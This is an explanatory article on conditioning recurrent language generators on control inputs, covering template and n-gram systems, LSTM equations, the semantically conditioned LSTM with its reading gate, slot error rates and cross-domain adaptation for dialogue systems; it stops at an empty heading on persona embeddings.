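# Conditioning recurrent language generators on extra inputs to control style and content

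## Recurrent language models and the idea of a control input

Natural language generation is the production of text in a human language by computer. Weather services use it to turn measurements into forecasts, and telephone systems use it to recommend restaurants. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, list the traditional steps: decide what to include, put it in order, group it into sentences, choose the words, decide how to refer to things, and build grammatical sentences. For decades engineers wrote separate components for these steps. From about 2015 researchers increasingly used one neural network to do most of this work, generating text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time.

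Such a network is a language model. It gives a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Text from a model like this resembles its training data, but a user has no handle on the subject or the manner. A control input supplies the handle. It is any signal that a generator receives besides the preceding text, to settle what it should write or how: a list of facts to convey, the identity of a speaker, a star rating. With a control input $c$ the model becomes a conditional language model:

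$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},c)$$

The only change is that every factor is now conditioned on $c$, so each token choice can depend on it. The formula does not determine how $c$ is fed into the network or whether the generated text will match it.

### Generators before recurrent networks

The most direct way to control a generator is to write its sentences by hand and leave gaps. In March 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported a small earthquake within three minutes, using a program that inserted the time, place and strength into a prepared text. The program could hardly go off topic, but templates become a problem when a system has many things to talk about. *Hybrid Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes template generators as hard to maintain and reuse, with too little variety in their sentences for conversation.

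Oh and Rudnicky, in *Stochastic Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2000), replaced the templates of a travel booking system with statistics from 107 dialogues between travel agents and customers. They labelled each utterance with a class, such as a question about the departure time, and swapped cities, dates and airlines for placeholders. They built a separate 5-gram model for each class, a table of how often each word follows the four words before it. To generate a sentence, the system sampled words from the model for the class it needed. It penalized candidate sentences that had the wrong length, repeated a placeholder, contained one with no value to fill it, or lacked a required one. The system took the first candidate without a penalty, or the best one when time ran out, and filled in the values. Seven people compared its output with that of templates on six calls and tended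 to prefer the new system, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

This is formally a conditional language model, with the utterance class as $c$, but the class only selected which model to run. The models shared no parameters, so a phrase common in one class did not help another, and each further distinction would have left less data to train each model. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an explanatory article on conditioning in neural networks, makes the same objection with image generators, arguing that separate models are workable for a few classes but not for thousands, and even less so for every combination of class, size and colour. The 5-gram tables also prevented a word from depending on anything more than four words back, which is partly why the penalties were necessary.

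Controlling style required different methods. In *Controlling User Perceptions of Linguistic Style* (2011), Mairesse and Walker built PERSONAGE, a generator that recommended and compared New York restaurants. Its 67 adjustable parameters were based on psychological findings about how personality shows in speech, and they controlled features such as verbosity, hedges like "kind of", tag questions, swearing and stuttering. Mairesse and Walker generated 160 utterances with random settings, had judges rate the personality each one conveyed, and trained statistical models to predict the settings from the ratings. Then 24 lay judges rated new utterances. The intended and perceived scores correlated at 0.80 for extraversion, 0.68 for agreeableness and 0.64 for emotional stability. The correlation for openness to experience was 0.41, just short of significance, and the correlation for conscientiousness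 was close to zero (−0.02).

So people could recognise a style that a trained generator had produced on request. However, the high correlations came from the contrast between the two ends of each scale, and the judges did not reliably perceive finer degrees. PERSONAGE also learned only which settings to use. Its sentence patterns came from a handwritten dictionary, so a new kind of message would have required new rules.

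### The recurrent language model

A recurrent neural network drops the fixed window. It keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of typically some hundreds of numbers, and updates it at each token: $h_t=\phi(h_{t-1},x_t)$, where $x_t$ is a learned vector for the current token. The state thus carries a summary of everything so far. An output layer turns it into one score per vocabulary item, $z=Vh_t+b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

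$$P(w_{t+1}=j\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)=\frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

In the simplest version $\phi$ multiplies its inputs by weight matrices and squashes the result. That makes long-range links hard to learn. The training signal that should connect the fortieth word to the second must pass back through 38 such steps, and it usually shrinks at each (the "vanishing gradient"). The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory cell $s_t$. Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015), in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, used the following form, shown here for one layer:

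$$\begin{aligned}
i_t&=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}+b_i)\\
f_t&=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b_f)\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1}+b_o)\\
g_t&=\tanh(W_g x_t+U_g h_{t-1}+b_g)\\
s_t&=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(s_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vector $g_t$ is candidate content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. The fifth line matters most because it passes old content to the next step through a multiplication by $f_t$ and an addition, so the cell keeps its value almost intact where $f_t$ is close to 1.

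Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the training texts:

$$L=-\sum_t \log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},c)$$

At every position, the network receives the true preceding tokens, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. The loss has no term that measures whether the text agrees with $c$. The network learns to use $c$ only as far as it helps predict the next token, and the preceding words often already contain the same information.

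Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on text the model has not seen. Lower values are better. If a model gives the three words of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

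Perplexity can barely change even when a control input affects a model's predictions. Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Low-Rank RNN Adaptation for Context-Aware Language Modeling*, gave an LSTM the star rating of each Yelp review, and perplexity fell only from 67.1 to 66.8. But when they computed the probability of a review under each of the five ratings and picked the highest, the model found the right rating 56.9% of the time. The rating had changed the model's predictions at a few words that reflected it, while most words were neutral. Mirowski and Vlachos (2015), in *Dependency Recurrent Neural Language Models for Sentence Completion*, saw a similar gap on a task of choosing the missing word, where perplexity kept falling in training long after accuracy had levelled off.

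### Producing and scoring text

To generate text, the program draws a token from the model's distribution, feeds it back in as the next input and repeats until it draws an end marker. Dividing the scores $z$ by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax sharpens the distribution, which makes the text safer and less varied. Many applications instead look for the single most probable text. There are too many possible texts to check them all, because their number grows exponentially with length. Always taking the most probable next token ("greedy" decoding) can miss the best text because of an early choice. Suppose "the" has probability 0.6 as a first word and its best continuation 0.3, while "it" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "the" and gets a pair with probability 0.18, although the best pair starting with "it" has probability 0.36. At each step, beam search extends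 each of its partial texts by every word in the vocabulary and keeps the $K$ most probable results. With $K=2$ it keeps both first words and so finds the better pair.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares an output with one or more human reference texts. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the fourth root of the product of the four shares. A word counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, and outputs shorter than the reference lose points. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. For a single sentence, if the reference is "the restaurant serves cheap Italian food" and the output is "the restaurant serves cheap Chinese food", the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. BLEU is then about 0.54, or 54 on the usual scale of 100, which is high for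 an output that names the wrong cuisine.

The score depends on the decoding method as well as the model. Cho (2016), in *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model*, took one English-to-Czech translation model and changed only the decoding. Greedy decoding scored 16.66 BLEU. Running it fifty times with random noise added to the hidden state, then keeping the output that was most probable under the noise-free model, scored up to 18.13.

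### Adding a control input

In 2012 Mikolov and Zweig, in *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, added a second input to a simple recurrent network. They called it a feature layer and connected it to both the hidden state and the output:

$$h_t=\sigma(Ux_t+Wh_{t-1}+Fc_t),\qquad y_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Vh_t+Gc_t)$$

Their $c_t$ was a vector of topic proportions, which a topic model computed from the previous 50 words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, adding this vector cut the perplexity of a network with 10 hidden units from 225.0 to 187.4, and that of a network with 100 units from 142.1 to 126.4. The relative gain shrank from 17% to 11%, perhaps because the larger network could track more of the topic without help. One network served all topics, so the data did not have to be split as it was in Oh and Rudnicky's work. Mikolov and Zweig used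 the network to score existing text and to rerank a speech recogniser's candidate transcriptions, not to generate text. The topic vector came from the preceding words, so it was not yet a control input in the sense used here, though they pointed out that the same layer could take outside information such as a user's habits.

Image captioning systems gave recurrent language models outside information to write about. *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (Cho, Courville and Bengio, 2015) reviews systems in which an encoder network compresses a picture into a vector $c$, and a recurrent decoder network writes a sentence conditioned on it. These systems did generate text about something specific, but the vector had a fixed size however much the picture contained. In translation systems of the same design, quality dropped quickly as the source sentences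 got longer. The vector's numbers also had no assigned meaning, so a user could not edit them to change one property of the caption.

A control input whose parts do have assigned meanings can go through the same door. The common method is concatenation: append $c$ to the word vector and let the first weight matrix grow to fit. The matrix then splits into a block for the word and a block for the control input:

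$$W\begin{bmatrix}x_t\\c\end{bmatrix}=W_x x_t+W_c c$$

If $c$ stays the same for the whole text, so does $W_c c$. Put this into the forget gate of the LSTM:

$$f_t=\sigma(W_x x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b'),\qquad b'=b_f+W_c c$$

The control input becomes a bias, a constant added before the squashing function, whose value is learned separately for each attribute. Jaech and Ostendorf point out that the same holds for the other gates. *A Deep Architecture for Semantic Parsing* (Grefenstette, Blunsom and colleagues, 2014) had proposed an additive scheme for a simpler, non-recurrent language model, which treats the condition like one extra word in the history.

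A constant bias can have a large effect on a gate. With a forget gate at 0.5, about 0.1% of a cell's content survives ten steps. Adding 2 before the sigmoid moves the gate to 0.88, and 28% survives. One attribute value can therefore give the network a much longer memory than another, as well as making different words more likely. Because the bias is simply added, training is also easier. Lipton and colleagues first trained a plain model on their beer reviews, then attached $c$ with all of $W_c$ at zero, so the conditional model started out exactly as good as the plain one.

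Concatenation is limited because $W_x$ and $U_f$ remain the same for every $c$. The control input cannot directly change how a word acts on the state; it can only add a shift that is the same for every word. *Conditional neural field for spatial dimension reduction of turbulence data* (2025), from a quite different field, describes concatenation as a historical baseline that takes little compute but typically gives only weak interaction between input and condition. Stronger methods let $c$ multiply the network's internal values or alter the weight matrices.

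### Where the control input can enter

Early encoder–decoder systems usually used $c$ only once, to set the decoder's state before the first token. The forget gate then multiplies this starting content at every step. With a gate value of 0.95, 36% of it remains after 20 words, which may be enough for a caption, but only about two ten-millionths remain after 300 steps. A network could in principle prevent this by learning to hold the gate at almost exactly 1 for the cells that carry $c$. But it would have to learn this from a training signal that weakens over the same distance, and those cells would be unavailable for anything else. Lipton and colleagues generated reviews character by character, over hundreds of steps, and therefore supplied $c$ again at each character. Repeating $c$ adds no new information, but it means the network does not have to preserve $c$ in its state.

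The control input can also enter at the output layer, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(Vh_t+Qc+b)$, where $Qc$ raises the scores of some words and lowers others regardless of the preceding words. When Jaech and Ostendorf gave a model the identity of a Chicago hotel, this term favoured "chicago", "michigan" and "wrigley". This method suits vocabulary and topic better than phrasing. In hotel reviews, the word "enough" is only 3% more likely with five stars than with one, but "do enough" (as in "could not do enough for you") is 30 times more likely, and a fixed adjustment to the score of "enough" cannot express that difference.

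Feeding $c$ in at every step also has a drawback when $c$ is a list of things to say. The bias for "mention the price" stays just as strong after the price has appeared, so only the hidden state can record what is still missing. A separate gate on $c$, such as the reading gate introduced in dialogue systems in 2015, lets the network reduce each item's signal as the text expresses it.

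## Dialogue acts as the control input: the semantically conditioned LSTM (2015)

The reading gate comes from a research group at the University of Cambridge that was building a spoken dialogue system for finding restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. In such a system one component turns the user's speech into text and another works out what the user wants. A dialogue manager then chooses the system's next move, a language generator puts the move into words, and a speech synthesiser reads them out. The control input is the message that the dialogue manager sends to the generator. Wen and Young (2015), in *Neural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give this example:

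`inform(name=Seven_Days, food=Chinese)`

Such a message is a dialogue act. Its act type is "inform", its slots are "name" and "food", and each slot has a value. The generator might express it as "Seven Days is a Chinese restaurant". The Cambridge system used eight act types and twelve slots for each domain (restaurants or hotels). It uses "confirm" to check that it recognized a value correctly and "reject" to report that nothing matches the user's request, while "goodbye" has no slots.

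The task is stricter than writing a caption or a review. The sentence must express every slot in the dialogue act and no others, because a user who asked for a cheap restaurant will act on the price information it gives. The group's existing generator, a set of handwritten templates tuned over years, met this requirement but had the usual drawbacks of templates.

### Placeholders and the act vector

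A few thousand example sentences are too few to teach a network restaurant names and telephone numbers, most of which appear only a few times. The group therefore delexicalised its data, replacing the slot values in the text with placeholder tokens before training, as Oh and Rudnicky had done. "Seven Days serves Chinese food" becomes "NAME serves FOOD food", as does the same sentence about any other restaurant and cuisine. The network learns and produces only delexicalised sentences, and a program puts the values back afterwards, so adding a new restaurant requires no retraining.

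The drawback is that the network never receives the slot values. In one published example, the "name" slot contains "dosa on fillmore and kiss seafood", two restaurants joined by "and". Some of the generated sentences continue with "is the only expensive restaurant" and others with "are the only expensive restaurants". The network had only the token NAME in place of the restaurants' names, so it could not determine whether the verb should be singular or plural.

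The network receives the dialogue act as a vector $d$ of zeros and ones. The vector has one block for the act type and one for each slot, and each block contains a single 1 (a "1-hot" encoding). After delexicalisation, a slot needs few entries. Wen (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Generation for Dialogue Systems*, lists five possibilities: the slot has a value to mention, the user does not care about it, the answer is yes, the answer is no, or the slot is absent. Chinese and Thai food therefore give the same vector, while "children allowed" and "children not allowed" give different ones.

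### The first system: a switch set by hand

Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks with Convolutional Sentence Reranking*, started from a simple recurrent network and fed the act vector $d_t$ into its hidden layer at every step, as Mikolov and Zweig had done with their topic vector. If $d_t$ stays the same throughout, the network leaves some slots out and mentions others twice. The group therefore added a rule. Once the placeholder for slot $k$ has appeared in the text, at step $t_k$, the program shrinks that slot's part of the vector:

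$$d_{k,t}=d_k\,\delta^{\,t-t_k}$$

With $\delta=1$ the rule has no effect. With $\delta=0.7$ about a quarter of the signal remains four words later, and with $\delta=0$ the signal disappears one step after the slot appears. This abrupt switching worked best. BLEU and the number of slot errors both improved substantially over the version without the rule. The program did not use slot errors to choose among outputs in this comparison, so the improvement came from the switch.

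The rest of the system did not trust the network's first attempt. Like Oh and Rudnicky's generator in 2000, it used over-generation and reranking: it sampled 20 or more candidate sentences for each act, scored them all, and kept the best. Two further networks did most of the scoring. A convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the sentence and averages their responses, guessed the dialogue act from the candidate's words. Each part of the guess that differed from the real act cost the candidate points. The second was a recurrent language model trained on reversed sentences. It catches errors that depend on what comes next, such as the choice between "a" and "an" before "exceptional restaurant", which the forward network makes before it knows the next word. The full score was

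$$R=-(\text{cost}_{\text{forward}}+\text{cost}_{\text{backward}}+\text{cost}_{\text{conv}}+\lambda\,\text{ERR})$$

where ERR is the number of missing or redundant slots. With $\lambda$ set to 100, a single slot error was usually enough to sink a candidate.

On 1,039 test examples with a total of 1,848 slots, the top-ranked sentences had no slot errors and scored 77.7 BLEU. Wen and colleagues also rebuilt Oh and Rudnicky's n-gram generator and applied the same penalty to its output. It still made about 48 errors in its best configuration and 635 in the one with the fewest classes. The reranker can only choose among the generated candidates, and the n-gram models too often produced no correct one. When the new system had to produce five different sentences per act instead of one, it needed about 50 candidates to eliminate the errors.

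Around 60 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared the system with the handwritten templates. They preferred the system's top-ranked sentence 55.2% of the time, and a sentence drawn at random from its top five 62.8% of the time. Both results were statistically significant, but the 52.9% preference for the system over the n-gram generator was not.

The switch worked by exact matching, so it failed for slots whose values don't appear word for word in the sentence. When the act contains `kidsallowed=no`, the sentence may say "does not allow children", "no kids" or "adults only", none of which includes a value that the program could have replaced with a placeholder. The same problem arises with `food=dontcare`, which means that any cuisine will do. For such slots, the signal stayed on for the whole sentence, and nothing prevented the network from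 repeating the information. The penalty on slot errors didn't catch these repetitions, because it also relied on counting placeholders. Only the convolutional reranker could detect mistakes with these slots, after the sentence had been generated. It improved results more on sentences with such slots than on the test set as a whole, but the group later called its handling of unusual slots "rather arbitrary". Wen's later version of the switch relied on a handmade dictionary of phrases for each slot, although the approach was supposed to end that kind of manual work.

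### The reading gate

In the same month, September 2015, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, replaced the rule with a gate that the network learns. Their SC-LSTM keeps the input, forget and output gates of an ordinary LSTM and adds a reading gate $r_t$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the act vector:

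$$\begin{aligned}
r_t&=\sigma(W_{wr}x_t+\alpha W_{hr}h_{t-1})\\
d_t&=r_t\odot d_{t-1}\\
s_t&=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t+\tanh(W_{dc}d_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line computes the gate from the word just written and the hidden state, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. Wen and colleagues describe $W_{wr}$ as a keyword detector and $W_{hr}$ as a key phrase detector. The word "children" alone can close the gate for the children slot, and the hidden state can carry information about the preceding "does not allow". Because the detectors are learned from whole sentences, they can respond to wordings that no programmer listed.

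The second line multiplies the act vector, which records what remains to be said, by the gate. No gate value exceeds 1, so an entry can shrink or stay the same but never grow. If the gate closes too early, the generator permanently loses the signal to express that item. Wen points out in his thesis that the design suits only sentences that express each slot exactly once.

The third line adds what remains of the dialogue act directly to the memory cell at every step, bypassing the input gate, whereas in the concatenation method the control input shifted all the gates. If a slot adds a constant amount $u$ at each step and the forget gate stays at 0.9, the accumulated total levels off at $10u$. Closing the reading gate stops new contributions but does not erase earlier ones, and about a third of the total would remain ten words later. To forget a slot sooner, the network must also use its forget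 gate. In 2016, Wen's group examined whether the cell is the best place for the control input to enter.

Wen and colleagues also built a deeper version with two LSTM layers of 80 hidden units each, in which the reading gate receives the hidden states of both layers. They replaced the backward language model with a second SC-LSTM trained on reversed sentences and dropped the convolutional reranker.

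### Teaching the gate when to close

To the usual cross-entropy loss, Wen and colleagues added two terms about the act vector:

$$F=-\sum_t\log P(w_{t+1}\mid w_0,\dots,w_t,d_t)+\lVert d_T\rVert+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta\,\xi^{\lVert d_{t+1}-d_t\rVert}$$

The term $\lVert d_T\rVert$ measures how much of the dialogue act is still marked as unexpressed after the last word. Penalizing it trains the network to mark everything as expressed by the end of the sentence.

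Together with the word prediction loss, this also trains the gate when to close. Until a slot has appeared, its entry helps the network predict the placeholder, so closing the gate too soon makes the predictions worse. Keeping the entry after that also hurts prediction, because people rarely state the same fact twice in a sentence. The loss is therefore lowest when the gate closes right after the mention. Nobody has to label which words in the training sentences express which slot, as some earlier trainable generators required.

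The last term discourages the network from switching off several slots at once. With $\eta=0.0001$ and $\xi=100$, the penalty for a step in which nothing changes is $0.0001\times100^0=0.0001$. It rises to $0.0001\times100=0.01$ for a total change of 1, such as one slot switching off completely, and to $0.0001\times100^2=1$ for a change of 2. The penalty for switching off two slots together is therefore about fifty times the penalty for switching them off one after the other. This assumes that the total change is the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. Wen and colleagues do not specify the norm, and with Euclidean length the penalty for switching off both together would be only about 0.07. Under either norm, the penalty grows so steeply that it also slightly favours fading a slot out across two steps (0.002 in total) over dropping it in one (0.01).

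Both extra terms apply during training, when the network reads sentences written by people. They shape how the gate responds to good sentences but cannot guarantee that it responds correctly to the sentences the network generates.

### One sentence, word by word

For the act `inform(name=Red Door Cafe, area=Cathedral Hill, kidsallowed=no)`, the table shows how the three slot entries of $d_t$ change as an SC-LSTM writes "NAME is in AREA and does not allow children". The values are invented to show how a well-trained gate would behave, and the table leaves out the act type.

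| Token just read | name | area | kids allowed = no | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | NAME |
| NAME | 0 | 1 | 1 | is |
| is | 0 | 1 | 1 | in |
| in | 0 | 1 | 1 | AREA |
| AREA | 0 | 0 | 1 | and |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1 | does |
| does | 0 | 0 | 1 | not |
| not | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| allow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | children |
| children | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (end) |

All three entries start at 1, and the network writes NAME. When it reads that token back in, the gate for the name drops to 0 and clears its entry, so the network is no longer prompted to write the name. The same happens with AREA. The third entry is still at 1 at that point, which favours "and" over a full stop. This last slot has no placeholder, so its gate has to respond to an ordinary phrase. The gate falls to 0.4 at "allow" and to 0.1 at "children", which leaves $0.4\times0.1=0.04$ of the entry. The vector is now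 almost empty, which makes the end marker more likely.

In training, this sentence would add $\lVert d_T\rVert=0.04$ and a total step penalty of about 0.023 to the loss. A gate that never closed would add 3 for the leftover slots, and a gate that dropped all three slots at the first word would add 100.

Wen and colleagues plotted the gates of their trained networks and found this kind of behaviour. Each gate had generally learned the words and phrases for its slot, with some errors where the training data had few examples.

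### Counting slot errors

The measure of success is the slot error rate:

$$\text{ERR}=\frac{p+q}{N}$$

Here $p$ is the number of requested slots that are missing from the text, $q$ the number of redundant ones, and $N$ the number requested. Suppose the requested slots are name, area and cuisine, and the output is "NAME serves FOOD food and has great FOOD dishes". The area is missing and the cuisine appears twice, so the rate is $(1+1)/3$, or 67%. For a whole test set, the rate is the total number of errors divided by the total number of requested slots.

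The program counts errors by looking for placeholders in the text. If the network had written "NAME is in AREA and allows children" for the Red Door Cafe, which does not allow children, the error rate would still be 0% because both placeholders are present.

The SC-LSTM also used this measure to rerank its candidates, with the score

$$R=-(F_{\text{forward}}+F_{\text{backward}}+\lambda\,\text{ERR})$$

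and again a large $\lambda$. The costs $F$ are those of the training formula, so a candidate should also lose points for whatever is left on its list at the end. This is the only part of the score that could react to a forgotten yes/no slot.

### Results on restaurants and hotels

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk created the data by reading real dialogues turn by turn and writing a natural reply for each of the system's acts. This yielded about 5,000 sentences per domain. After delexicalisation, these covered 248 distinct acts for restaurants and 164 for hotels, with an average of about two slots each. Three fifths of the sentences were used for training, and one fifth each for validation and testing. The neural generators and the n-gram models produced 20 candidates for each act. Scores were computed on the top five after reranking and averaged over five networks with different random starting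 weights. For BLEU, all human sentences written for the same delexicalised act served as references.

| Generator | Restaurants: BLEU | Restaurants: slot errors | Hotels: BLEU | Hotels: slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | 45.1 | 0.0% | 56.0 | 0.0% |
| Most similar training example | 60.2 | 0.87% | 67.6 | 1.87% |
| Class-based n-grams | 62.7 | 8.70% | 73.4 | 5.35% |
| Simple recurrent network, no gate | 70.6 | 4.15% | 81.3 | 3.14% |
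| LSTM, no gate | 71.4 | 1.79% | 81.7 | 1.93% |
| Simple recurrent network, hand-set gate | 71.0 | 1.52% | 81.5 | 1.74% |
| LSTM, hand-set gate | 71.7 | 0.63% | 81.8 | 1.53% |
| SC-LSTM, one layer | 71.1 | 0.62% | 80.2 | 0.78% |
| SC-LSTM, two layers | 73.1 | 0.46% | 83.2 | 0.41% |

The templates made no slot errors, and none of the learned generators matched that. The templates' BLEU scores were low because their fixed phrasings differ from what the workers wrote, not because the sentences were wrong. For an operator who cares only about accuracy, the results in the table favor keeping the templates. The neural generators have the advantage that they came close to this accuracy without handwritten sentences, and people preferred their output.

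For the human test, judges saw sentences from four of the systems for 1,000 new restaurant acts. They rated each sentence out of 3 for informativeness (whether it contained everything in the act) and naturalness (whether a person could have said it), and they also chose between two systems at a time. The two-layer SC-LSTM scored 2.58 for informativeness and 2.51 for naturalness, and the one-layer version scored 2.59 and 2.50. The simple recurrent network with the hand-set gate scored 2.53 and 2.42, which was significantly worse than the two-layer model only on naturalness. The n-gram models scored 2.46 and 2.45, which was significantly worse than the two-layer model only on informativeness.

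In direct comparisons, judges preferred the two-layer SC-LSTM to the hand-gated network 64.3% of the time and to the n-gram models 62.3% of the time. They preferred the one-layer version to the n-gram models 59.1% of the time. All three results were statistically significant. The paper does not mark as significant the 57% preference for the one-layer version over the hand-gated network or the 52.4% preference for two layers over one.

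### How much the learned gate adds

Wen and colleagues conclude that the SC-LSTM does best on both automatic measures and that people strongly prefer it. This holds for the two-layer model, but the claim about the learned gate is harder to support because the systems in the table differ in more than one way.

The fairest comparison is between the two one-layer LSTMs, which differ mainly in their gates. On restaurants their error rates are nearly identical, at 0.62% and 0.63%. If the test set had about as many slots as the one for the first system, five outputs per act would contain around 9,200 slots, and the two models would differ by about one slot. On hotels the learned gate makes about half as many errors, 0.78% against 1.53%. This looks like a real advantage, although the table doesn't show how much results varied across the five networks. The learned gate has slightly lower BLEU scores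 in both domains, lower even than with no gate. The two-layer model does best on both measures in both domains, but the table has no two-layer LSTM with a hand-set gate, so some or all of its lead may come from the second layer.

The human test has the same gap because it left out the strongest competing system, the LSTM with the hand-set gate. The judges saw a hand-set gate only in a simple recurrent network, so their preference for the SC-LSTM may be due as much to the LSTM as to the learned gate.

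Reranking makes the error rates even harder to interpret, because they describe sentences that had already passed a filter for errors. If half of a generator's sentences contained a slot error, at random, then 20 candidates would still include at least five correct ones more than 99% of the time, and the reranker would find them. A generator that often makes errors can therefore still have a low error rate after reranking. Real errors probably cluster in acts with few training examples, where most of the 20 candidates contain errors, so the rates in the table mainly reflect these acts.

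The error rate also leaves out the yes/no and "don't care" slots that motivated the reading gate, so a generator that always got them wrong would score no worse. The published examples look good. For a hotel search where the user had no preference about dogs, the two-layer model produced "there are 182 hotels if you do not care whether dogs are allowed" and four sensible variants. But a few examples do not give an error rate for these slots, and the informativeness ratings cover all slots together. Wen's thesis describes a version of the measure that searches for phrases from a handmade dictionary and so can count some of these slots, but Wen treats even this version as an approximation, usable only in simple domains with short sentences.

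Later work by the same group gives a reason to be cautious about the 2015 error rates. In *Variational Cross-domain Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Tseng, Kreyssig and colleagues (2018) trained an SC-LSTM on four domains at once and generated ten sentences per act. Slot error rates were 2.98% for restaurants and 1.67% for hotels, two to five times the 2015 figures. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. In particular, Tseng and colleagues do not mention choosing among the ten sentences by their slot errors, and the lack of such a step could explain much of the gap. They also built a successor that started the SC-LSTM from a random vector drawn for each sentence, which cut the overall error rate from 2.96% to 2.15%. One of their printed samples is for a restaurant called La Mediterranee, with `kidsallowed=no` in the act. Four of the five generated sentences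 say that children are not allowed, but the fifth says that the restaurant serves Middle Eastern food "and allow childs". The E2E challenge of 2017 made such errors much easier to study.

### New domains

The thousands of sentences covered only 248 and 164 distinct acts, so most test sentences probably expressed acts that also occurred in training. Even copying the most similar training example gave an error rate of just 0.87% on restaurants. The results show that the SC-LSTM could express familiar combinations of slots, but not how it would handle new ones. In *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016) acknowledged this weakness and collected data for two harder domains, laptops and televisions. They listed every possible combination of act type and slots, about 13,000 for laptops and 7,000 for televisions, and had workers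 write one sentence for each. A generator tested on these data has to reuse phrases it learned from one combination in another.

Collecting sentences on this scale is expensive, and *Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue System* (2017) describes the need for data annotated with dialogue acts as a recurring problem of such systems. An obvious way to reduce the data needed is to train a generator in one domain and then continue training it on a little data from the next. This transfers general knowledge of English but doesn't help with the new slots. An SC-LSTM trained on laptops has no usable weights for screen size, because that entry of the act vector was never active during training and the reading gate never learned which words express it.

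Wen and colleagues got around this with a method they call data counterfeiting. They sorted the slots of both domains into three classes: properties a user can search by, properties a user can only ask about, and yes/no properties. In each laptop sentence, a program then replaced every slot that televisions lack with a random television slot of the same class. For example, it could turn "Zeus 19 is a heavy laptop with a 500GB memory" into "Apollo 73 is a U76 television with a 29-inch screen", where U76 is a product family. The generator trained first on these invented sentences and then on a small number of real ones. The invented sentences preserve the link between an entry in the act vector and a phrase in the text, so the reading gate can learn to close at the right places before the generator trains on any real television data. In tests, this reduced slot errors substantially compared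 with ordinary continued training.

Their second idea changed what the network was trained for. In discriminative training, the generator writes 50 candidate sentences $\Omega$ for an act $d_i$, a program compares each with the human sentence $\Omega_i$, and the network shifts probability towards the better ones:

$$F=-\sum_{\Omega}p(\Omega\mid d_i)\,L(\Omega,\Omega_i),\qquad L=\text{BLEU}-\text{ERR}$$

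The probabilities $p$ are rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidates and sharpened, so that the most likely ones dominate. Suppose the more likely of two candidates has a BLEU of 0.6 but omits one of two slots, so its $L$ is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. The other has a BLEU of 0.5 and no slot errors, so its $L$ is 0.5. Training lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second. Unlike the word prediction loss, this objective depends directly on whether the network's own text agrees with the control input. But ERR again counts placeholders, so it misses the same errors as the slot error rate. Discriminative training improved both BLEU and slot errors, and the slot errors were easier to reduce.

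Human judges rated generators adapted from laptops to televisions with a tenth of the television data, about 700 sentences. A generator trained only on those sentences scored 2.00 out of 3 for informativeness, and one trained on all the television data scored 2.54. Counterfeit data raised the small-data generator's score to 2.45, and discriminative training raised it further to 2.51, no longer significantly below the full-data score. The adapted generators still scored lower for naturalness, at 2.22 and 2.19 against 2.36 with full data. In direct comparisons, judges chose the adapted generators over the one trained only on the 700 sentences more than 80% of the time. They showed no significant preference between the two adapted generators but preferred the full-data generator to both.

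The generators adapted in the other direction, from televisions to laptops, also remained significantly behind in informativeness (2.52 against 2.64). The remaining difficulty was the large number of slot combinations. Tseng and colleagues later trained an SC-LSTM on three full domains and a few hundred sentences from the fourth, without counterfeit data. Its slot error rate was 5.4% when the new domain was hotels, the simplest of the four, but 24.5% for televisions and 27.6% for laptops. Wen released the four datasets, their counterfeit versions, and code for the SC-LSTM and its main rivals in the toolkit *RNNLG*.

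## Speaker identity as the control input: persona embeddings (2016)

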